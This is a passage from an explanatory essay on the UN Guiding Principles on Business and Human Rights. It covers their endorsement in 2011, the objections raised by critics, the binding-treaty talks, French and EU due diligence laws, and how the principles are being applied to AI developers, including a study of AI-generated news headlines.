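These decisions made the principles harder to oppose. A government that had just accepted Ruggie's wording at the OECD could hardly reject it in Geneva three weeks later. Companies also had reason to want a single standard, since competing UN and OECD rules would have been worse for them than either alone. Ruggie wrote in 2014 that some of his efforts had succeeded only in part and that some of the outcome was luck. The OECD, for example, happened to be revising its guidelines when his draft was ready.

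The two business federations that had attacked the Norms then asked the Council to endorse the principles. The International Trade Union Confederation also endorsed them, calling them "the next important step at the international level".

### From "welcomes" to "endorses"

Ruggie asked the Council for approval in stages. In 2008 he recommended only that it support the three-part framework. On 18 June, in resolution 8/7, *Mandate of the Special Representative of the Secretary-General* (2008), the Council welcomed the framework, extended his mandate by three years and asked for "concrete and practical recommendations" on putting the framework into effect.

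Olivier De Schutter, a law professor and then the UN's expert on the right to food, saw this as clever tactics. In his foreword to *Human Rights Obligations of Business* (2013), edited by Surya Deva and David Bilchitz, he wrote that the 2008 framework was so lean that hardly anyone had reason to challenge it. By the time Ruggie added the details, "the trap had closed", because governments and business had already accepted the premises. They could still have disputed the details. The trials and the OECD's decision probably help explain why so few did.

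On 16 June 2011 the Council endorsed the principles in resolution 17/4. According to Ruggie, neither the Council nor the Commission before it had endorsed a normative text that governments had not negotiated. Endorsement gave the principles the political backing that the Norms had lacked, but it placed no new legal obligations on states. The resolution had five main sponsors and 38 co-sponsors. The co-sponsors included Australia and the United States, which had both voted against creating Ruggie's mandate in 2005.

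The Council also left room for stronger rules. It recognised the principles as guidance on which "further progress can be made", "without foreclosing any other long-term development, including further enhancement of standards". Both supporters and opponents of a treaty could therefore accept the resolution without giving up their position.

To continue the work, the Council created a Working Group of five independent experts for an initial three years. Their main task was to promote the principles and help governments and others apply them. They could also visit countries, recommend ways to improve access to remedy, and receive information from any source, including people whose rights were at stake. The Council added an annual two-day Forum on Business and Human Rights, open to governments, companies, unions, campaign groups and affected people.

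The Council adopted the resolution without a vote, which means that no member insisted on one. Ruggie describes the endorsement as unanimous, although Ecuador disagreed with the text and let it pass. In its statement to the *17th Session of the Human Rights Council*, Ecuador said that it would not stand in the way of consensus. It then objected that the principles lacked several basic elements and that the resolution failed to address the main purpose of the mandate, "the creation of a binding international human rights legal framework".

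Ecuador was wrong about the mandate, since none of the five tasks the Commission set in 2005 was to prepare a binding framework. But other governments may have shared its reservations. Bolivia, Cuba, Nicaragua and Venezuela had all co-sponsored the 2008 resolution but did not co-sponsor this one. That is only a hint, because governments may choose not to co-sponsor a resolution for many reasons.

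### The objections of 2011

Human rights organisations were also dissatisfied, mostly for a different reason. The day before the decision, a group of them criticised the draft resolution in the International Commission of Jurists' *Joint Civil Society Statement on Business and Human Rights* (2011). They said the resolution concentrated on spreading incomplete principles, gave the Working Group no mandate to examine alleged abuses or assess gaps in legal protection, and did not commit the Council to developing stronger standards and ways of holding companies to account.

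Human Rights Watch (2011) was harsher on the day of the endorsement. Its business and human rights director, Arvind Ganesan, said the Council had in effect left things as they were, with companies "encouraged, but not obliged" to respect human rights. He called the planned Forum "another talk shop". The organisation also complained that the principles discuss access to justice without mentioning the established human right to an effective remedy.

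De Schutter also pointed out that the principles ask home states only to make clear that they expect their companies to respect human rights abroad. Yet the UN committee that monitors the treaty on economic, social and cultural rights had said in May 2011 that governments should take steps to prevent abuses abroad by companies based in their territory, and it had taken a similar position as early as 2000. Such committees interpret treaties but can't bind governments, so Ruggie could defend his wording as a description of what states accepted. It was still a cautious choice on the question that matters most when a host government can't or won't act.

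Ruggie had responded to the calls for a treaty in his speech of 30 May. He feared that trying to "squeeze all elements of business and human rights" into one instrument would revive the deadlock from before 2005. He was open to a narrower instrument on gross abuses, those that might amount to international crimes. National authorities disagreed about whether the international prohibitions on such abuses applied to companies, which left both victims and businesses uncertain. These abuses were also most frequent in places such as war zones, where the ordinary system of human rights protection can't be expected to work.

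Human Rights Watch cited a treaty on domestic workers' rights as evidence that binding rules were achievable. The International Labour Organization adopted it on the same day that the Council endorsed the principles, and it set detailed duties for governments to regulate employment agencies and investigate complaints. But the treaty covered only one group of workers and placed its obligations on states, so it is better evidence for the kind of limited instrument that Ruggie favoured than for a treaty on all of business and human rights.

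Ruggie's argument was a reasonable reply to Ecuador, but it did not address what human rights organisations most wanted from the resolution, which was for someone to examine how companies and governments were behaving. The Council could have given the Working Group that task without a treaty. Ruggie left the choice of follow-up to the Council and recommended only that it provide practical help, especially to developing countries and smaller firms, and keep all interested groups involved. According to Human Rights Watch, business organisations opposed closer scrutiny. The Working Group could visit countries and gather information, which went somewhat beyond publicity, but it had no explicit mandate to investigate specific complaints, such as a villager's complaint against a mine.

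### Who was part of the consensus

In his chapter *Treating human rights lightly* (2013), Surya Deva, a law professor in Hong Kong, called the claimed consensus fragile and hollow. He argued that in seeking agreement, Ruggie had stopped looking for robust ways to hold companies accountable and had settled for whatever the opponents of the Norms would accept. Deva saw the same shift in Ruggie's use of "impacts" where a human rights lawyer would write "violations", which he thought made abuse sound like a management problem.

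Deva is right that seeking acceptability limited the result. Ruggie acknowledged in 2014 that his way of working restricted how much the principles could achieve at one go. But the criticism depends on a stronger alternative having been available, and the Commission's treatment of the Norms suggests that none was. The criticism is more convincing about the Working Group, where campaigners had proposed a specific and fairly modest addition.

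In their introduction to the 2013 book, Deva and Bilchitz made the more serious charge that Ruggie, despite consulting widely, had been unwilling to meet victims of corporate abuse. They also wrote that business had gained influence over the process at the expense of civil society. Larry Catá Backer, an American legal scholar, reviewed the book in *At the 2nd U.N. Forum on Business and Human Rights* (2013). He found the charge of favouring business unconvincing, based on his own dealings with Ruggie and his study of the drafting. But he agreed that Ruggie had chosen not to engage with victims, although the third pillar, on remedy, gave him an obvious basis for doing so.

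Ruggie's *Comments on "Human Rights Obligations of Business"* (2013) welcomed the book's other contributions but accused its editors of insinuation and of misrepresenting key facts. His accounts describe meeting affected individuals, community leaders and workers' representatives during site visits, and communities took part in the grievance trials. If the editors meant that he had no contact with affected people, these accounts contradict them.

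A narrower version of the charge is harder to dismiss. Companies tested due diligence for a year and a half and could report what was unworkable. Villagers and workers mostly met Ruggie during visits to company operations, often in meetings arranged by campaign groups or union federations. They could tell him what had happened to them, but there is little sign that they had a comparable chance to test his proposals, except in the grievance trials. Tara Melish and Errol Meidinger's *Protect, Respect, Remedy and Participate* (2011) makes a related criticism of the framework itself. It calls for a fourth element, participation, under which people would take a direct part in monitoring and enforcing the rules. The principles do tell companies to consult those they may harm, but the companies still make the decisions.

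Ruggie worried that criticism like Deva's would weaken support for the principles. In May 2016, however, Deva joined the Working Group responsible for promoting them. Nissen (2016) reports that the Council's president acknowledged the appointment was controversial. Deva planned to prioritize access to remedy.

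## What the soft-law approach led to, and its use as a model for AI companies

Ruggie argued for soft law because he expected governments and companies to adopt a non-binding standard, and lawmakers to later turn parts of it into binding rules. Adoption was quick, and the OECD and others were using his wording even before the Council voted in 2011. Binding rules took longer and have come mainly from Europe. Meanwhile, governments have been negotiating the kind of treaty Ruggie advised against.

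### The treaty talks

On 26 June 2014 the UN Human Rights Council set up an intergovernmental working group to draft a binding instrument on transnational companies. The Council's *Elaboration of an international legally binding instrument on transnational corporations* (2014) records 20 votes for, 14 against and 13 abstentions, so fewer than half of the 47 members supported the decision. China, India, Russia and South Africa voted in favour. The United States, Japan, South Korea and every EU country on the Council voted against. Many of the largest multinationals are based in the countries that opposed it.

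A footnote to the resolution excluded local businesses registered under domestic law, whereas the Guiding Principles apply to all companies. The footnote would have left out most of the garment factories in the Rana Plaza building in Bangladesh, which had collapsed a year earlier, killing more than 1,130 people. Those factories were local firms that employed the workers directly and supplied foreign brands. Later drafts of the treaty covered all businesses.

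The day after the vote, the Council extended the mandate of the expert Working Group that promotes the Guiding Principles by three years, according to ASIL's legal commentary *Human Rights Council Resolutions 26/9 and 26/22*. Nobody asked for a vote on the extension.

Ecuador, which had complained in 2011 that the principles were not binding, chairs the treaty talks. In October 2025 the chair said he intended to finish them within two years, according to ESCR-Net (2026), a network of campaign groups that supports the treaty. But when more than 35 states met in May 2026, they were still debating the preamble and article 1. ESCR-Net reported disputes over environmental language, and campaigners feared that governments would weaken the provisions on liability and access to courts.

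The twelfth round of treaty talks was held in Geneva in mid-October 2026. Friends of the Earth International's *UN Binding Treaty negotiations kick off as Checkmate on corporate power nears*, a campaign statement issued during the session, described a strong treaty as "on the horizon". The chair plans a revised draft for 2027, and Franciscans International's *UN prepares to continue negotiations on new treaty for transnational corporations* mentions a general perception that the process may end that year. CIDSE (2026), a network of Catholic development agencies that supports a treaty, asked negotiators to put substance before speed and called the EU's engagement crucial.

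The twelve years without a treaty are consistent with Ruggie's warning that a comprehensive negotiation would stall, but they don't prove that his approach was better, because the principles themselves may have made a treaty less likely. A government that opposes binding rules can point to the principles as its alternative. Britain voted against the talks in 2014, and its *UK Statement for the Open-Ended Intergovernmental Working Group on Transnational Corporations* in October 2025 began by restating the country's commitment to the Guiding Principles.

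### Due diligence becomes law

France also voted against the treaty talks, but in March 2017 it passed its own binding law. The duty of vigilance law covers companies with at least 5,000 employees in France or 10,000 worldwide, counting subsidiaries. Each company must publish and carry out a plan covering its own activities, its subsidiaries, and the suppliers and subcontractors with which it has an established relationship. Under the plan, the company has to map risks, assess business partners regularly, act to prevent serious harm, provide a channel for alerts and track results. These requirements are close to Ruggie's due diligence process, but courts can enforce them.

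People harmed by a company can claim damages if a proper plan would have prevented the harm, but they have to prove that link themselves. The law originally included fines as well, but France's Constitutional Council struck them out before the law took effect because the duties were too vague to justify a penalty. Flexible wording had helped Ruggie win agreement from very different companies and governments, but the French ruling showed that it can also make breaches harder to punish.

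Courts can also order a company to improve its plan. In December 2023 a Paris court ordered La Poste, the French postal group, to draw up a more precise map of its risks, and an appeal court upheld the ruling in 2025. The case had begun with a trade union's complaint about the group's subcontractors. The order may protect workers later, but it did not award anyone compensation.

The Guiding Principles were only partly responsible for the French law. Campaigners and legislators pushed for it after the Rana Plaza disaster, which gave them an argument that no UN text could have provided. The principles gave legislators a procedure they could adapt once they had decided to act.

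The EU followed with its Corporate Sustainability Due Diligence Directive, which became law on 24 May 2024 after two years of negotiation. On 26 February 2025, the European Commission proposed simplifying it, according to the law firm Clifford Chance (2026). *Directive (EU) 2026/470* (2026) put the cuts into law. The table draws on summaries by the law firm Eubelius and on ESG Post's *EU Council approves simplified sustainability reporting and due diligence rules*.

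| | Directive of 2024 | After the cuts of 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| EU companies covered | More than 1,000 employees and €450 million in turnover | More than 5,000 employees and €1.5 billion in turnover |
| Non-EU companies covered | More than €450 million in EU turnover | More than €1.5 billion in EU turnover |
| Civil liability | Common EU rules, which courts had to apply even if foreign law governed the claim | Left to national law |
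| Climate transition plan | Required | Not required |

The companies still covered must look for harm in their own operations, subsidiaries and supply chains. The European Parliament's *Certain corporate sustainability reporting and due diligence requirements (Omnibus I)* explains that they begin with a broad survey based only on reasonably available information. They then examine the areas where harm is most likely and most severe. If several areas are equally serious, they may start with their direct business partners. They must still act on what they find, provide remedy for harm they cause and accept complaints. Fines can reach 3 per cent of worldwide turnover. Member states must write the rules into national law by July 2028, and companies must comply by July 2029, 18 years after the Council endorsed the principles.

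The survey rule could weaken the process where it is most needed. Reasonably available information is likely to be scarcest for distant suppliers in badly governed countries, where Ruggie had found the worst allegations. A company might therefore miss a serious abuse without breaking the rule.

The change to liability matters for people like the villagers in the earlier example, whom police shot near a foreign company's gold mine. If they sued the company in Europe, the court would ordinarily apply the law of the country where they were hurt, which might give them no claim. The 2024 directive would have made the court apply European liability rules instead. Now, whether the court does so depends on which European country they sue in.

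EU governments justified the higher thresholds by arguing that large companies are better able to influence their supply chains, ESG Post reports. Ruggie had refused to base responsibility on influence. The directive doesn't bring back the "sphere of influence", because it uses size only to decide which companies have the legal duty. But it exempts smaller firms that may be causing severe harm, leaving them with a responsibility under the Guiding Principles that no law enforces.

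Ruggie was right that soft law could become binding, but the cuts to the directive show that binding rules can then be weakened before companies have had to comply. The Commission's guidelines may affect how much companies must do in practice to meet the remaining duties. Human Rights Watch sent the Commission a submission on the directive in July 2026, according to its *Robust Guidelines for EU Companies Vital to Accountability Law* (2026).

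### What companies did

Company practice lagged well behind official adoption. For its 2020 Corporate Human Rights Benchmark, the World Benchmarking Alliance, a non-profit that ranks companies, examined about 230 large firms in agriculture, clothing, oil and mining, electronics and car making. It scored them mainly on what they had published about their policies, due diligence and handling of complaints. Nearly half scored zero on every due diligence indicator.

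This was nine years after the Council's endorsement, and these were large, visible companies with more resources than most. A company that scored zero may have done work that it never published. But under the principles, companies should communicate how they deal with harm, so publishing nothing would still fall short.

A high score would be even weaker evidence, because a company can publish a thorough risk assessment while its suppliers' workers are paid as badly as before. To find out whether due diligence reduces harm, researchers would need to compare outcomes such as injuries, unpaid wages or evictions over time at companies that adopted it and at similar companies that did not. The number of laws and the benchmark's scores can't be used to determine this, so the principles' success as a standard doesn't show that they have protected people.

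### Who applies the principles to AI

The UN human rights office, OHCHR, began applying the principles to technology companies in 2019 through its B-Tech project. The project publishes guidance on what the three pillars mean for digital products, and in 2023 it issued a taxonomy of the risks that generative AI poses to particular human rights.

The Council's expert Working Group also reported on how governments and businesses should buy and deploy AI systems in line with the principles. Its chair, Lyra Jakulevičienė, presented the report in June 2025 and called for urgent action to close gaps in regulation, according to the session record, GCHRAGD's *Interactive Dialogue with the Working Group on the Issue of Human Rights* (2025). Procurement is a practical place to start, because a government can make due diligence a condition of a contract without first passing a law on AI.

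The OECD published its *Due Diligence Guidance for Responsible AI* on 19 February 2026, according to Petterson's *Analysis of the OECD Due Diligence Guidance for Responsible AI*. The voluntary guidance is for companies that supply, develop or use AI. It applies the OECD's guidelines for multinationals, whose human rights chapter copied Ruggie's text in 2011. The OECD lists six steps on its page for the guidance. The middle four are Ruggie's due diligence process, and the first and last correspond to his policy commitment and his principle on remedy.

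The guidance shows where existing frameworks for managing AI risk already cover each step, so a company does not have to start over. The OECD considers those frameworks less thorough on consulting affected people and on remedy, and expects its own approach to add most there.

OECD Watch, a civil society network that had lobbied for a stronger text, considered the guidance useful but was disappointed that it failed to identify the many risks AI poses to people and the environment. The omission matters because a general procedure only helps companies that know which risks to look for, and many AI companies have little experience of human rights work.

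Google has committed to upholding the Guiding Principles, and in 2019 it applied them to an AI tool that recognises celebrities in images and video. It hired BSR, a business network and consultancy, to assess the tool, then restricted it to approved media and entertainment customers and allowed celebrities to opt out. These limits mattered because the tool could have helped customers track people. But the case is stronger evidence that a willing company can use the process than that the process restrains an unwilling one, because Google chose the assessor and decided what to do with the advice.

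### A test on news headlines

Researchers have also used the principles to evaluate AI models directly. In *Assessing Human Rights Risks in AI*, Raman, Chabot and Popken (2025) adapted Ruggie's criteria for severity. Their method has three stages: choose a task in which a model could affect people's rights, design measurements of the risk, and interpret the results for each right. They measured how bad a harm would be, whom it would affect and how likely it was. They did not measure whether the harm could be remedied, because that depends on who is using the model, but they considered it at the final stage.

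They tried this on political journalism, using Donald Trump's false claim in a September 2024 debate that Haitian immigrants in Springfield, Ohio, were eating people's pets. They collected news articles about the claim from 14 outlets and asked five models to write headlines for them, with 12 versions of the instructions. The rights at stake were access to information and freedom of thought.

Overall, 53.3 per cent of the headlines explicitly corrected the claim, 28.2 per cent discredited it indirectly and 18.5 per cent did neither. Claude Sonnet 3.7 did best, with no correction in 13.8 per cent of its headlines, and LLaMA 4 Maverick did worst, with 24.8 per cent. The models rarely changed an article's political slant, significantly amplifying it in 3 per cent of cases and reversing it in 0.2 per cent.

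The differences between models may be unreliable because Raman and colleagues used keywords to sort the headlines, and this method agreed with human labels only 79 per cent of the time. It could therefore misclassify about as many headlines as the models left uncorrected. One headline in the uncorrected group was about a mayor managing a growing Haitian population and didn't mention pets.

The study also shows how difficult it is to combine measurements into one judgement about rights. When Claude failed to correct the claim, 72.8 per cent of its headlines named Haitians, the highest rate of any model, and Raman and colleagues treated this as a wider risk to Haitians. But Claude failed least often. Multiplying its failure rate by 72.8 per cent shows that about 10 per cent of all its headlines both left the claim uncorrected and named Haitians. A model that named Haitians less often when it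 failed could still produce more harmful headlines if it failed more often.

These models are now out of date, so the lasting contribution is the method, which turns a broad duty to assess harm into a test that others can repeat on a new model. But it can't replace the rest of due diligence. The researchers measured headlines, not their effect on readers, and a newsroom following the principles would also need to consult the people affected and act on what it learned.

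### The case for copying Ruggie's approach

The OECD, Google, and Raman and colleagues all borrowed the content of the principles (due diligence or the criteria for severity). Copying Ruggie's process would mean having an independent expert, rather than governments, write new standards for AI and then seek endorsement. The arguments for doing this are largely inferences from Ruggie's case.

No global treaty directly binds AI companies, and the treaty talks on business and human rights suggest that one could take more than a decade. An expert who controls the draft can avoid some of the bargaining that slows a treaty. AI companies also work across borders, as mining and clothing companies do, so a standard that applies wherever a company operates could cover places where national law is weak.

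Raman and colleagues make a related argument for the content, which is that human rights are internationally recognised and apply across countries, and that human rights law carries legal weight that abstract ethical principles lack. The treaties do have that legal weight as they apply to states, but the Guiding Principles do not.

The strongest practical argument for using the Guiding Principles as a model for AI companies is probably that a procedure already exists. Ruggie had to persuade people that companies had any responsibility beyond national law, but AI companies can start from a standard that governments and business have already accepted. *The OECD’s new responsible AI guidance*, a post on the organisation's AI site, promotes the guidance as "internationally agreed" and "government-backed". This existing agreement is also a reason not to repeat the whole process, since a second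 mandate might reopen questions that the first one settled.

### The case against

Campaigners for the treaty reject the voluntary approach altogether. In a joint statement published by ESCR-Net in 2026, they said governments began the talks because voluntary approaches had "failed to stop widespread violations and abuses". The benchmark supports part of this complaint, since many large companies had published no evidence of due diligence. The objection is stronger for AI because soft law is no longer the only option. The EU adopted its AI Act in 2024, with binding rules that vary with the level of risk, without waiting for a global standard.

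The EU's binding due diligence law has limited reach over AI because it concentrates on a company's own operations and suppliers, and generally leaves out what customers do with a product. A large AI developer might have to check the working conditions of the people who label its data, but not how a police force uses its model. The Guiding Principles are broader, since they cover harm linked to a company's products through its business relationships, including those with customers.

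Time is another difficulty. Ruggie's mandate took six years, and large companies won't have to comply with the EU directive until 18 years after the endorsement. The five models in the headline study went out of date in little more than a year. A standard about procedures ages more slowly than one about particular models, which is an advantage of Ruggie's approach, but a slow process would still leave several generations of AI without agreed rules. Adapting an existing standard seems to be faster. The OECD updated its guidelines for multinationals in 2023 and published the AI guidance less than three years later, though OECD Watch's criticism suggests the guidance could have been more specific.

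The hardest problem concerns risks that fall on everyone. Ruggie designed his process around people a company can identify and consult, such as factory workers or villagers beside a mine. If an AI system could help someone cause a pandemic, everyone would be at risk. No company could meaningfully consult the whole population, and a complaints office or compensation would do little for people who had died.

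The principles cover such risks because they apply to potential as well as actual harm, and a catastrophe that killed millions would rank first on any reading of severity. But they were written for companies that can usually learn from earlier cases, and they don't specify what probability of an unprecedented disaster is acceptable or who should decide. Competition can also limit what one company's due diligence achieves. An AI company that delays a dangerous model may lose customers to a rival that releases one, which could leave the danger to the public almost unchanged. Ruggie had recognised the same problem among states and companies competing for investment, and for AI it points towards limits that every developer has to follow.
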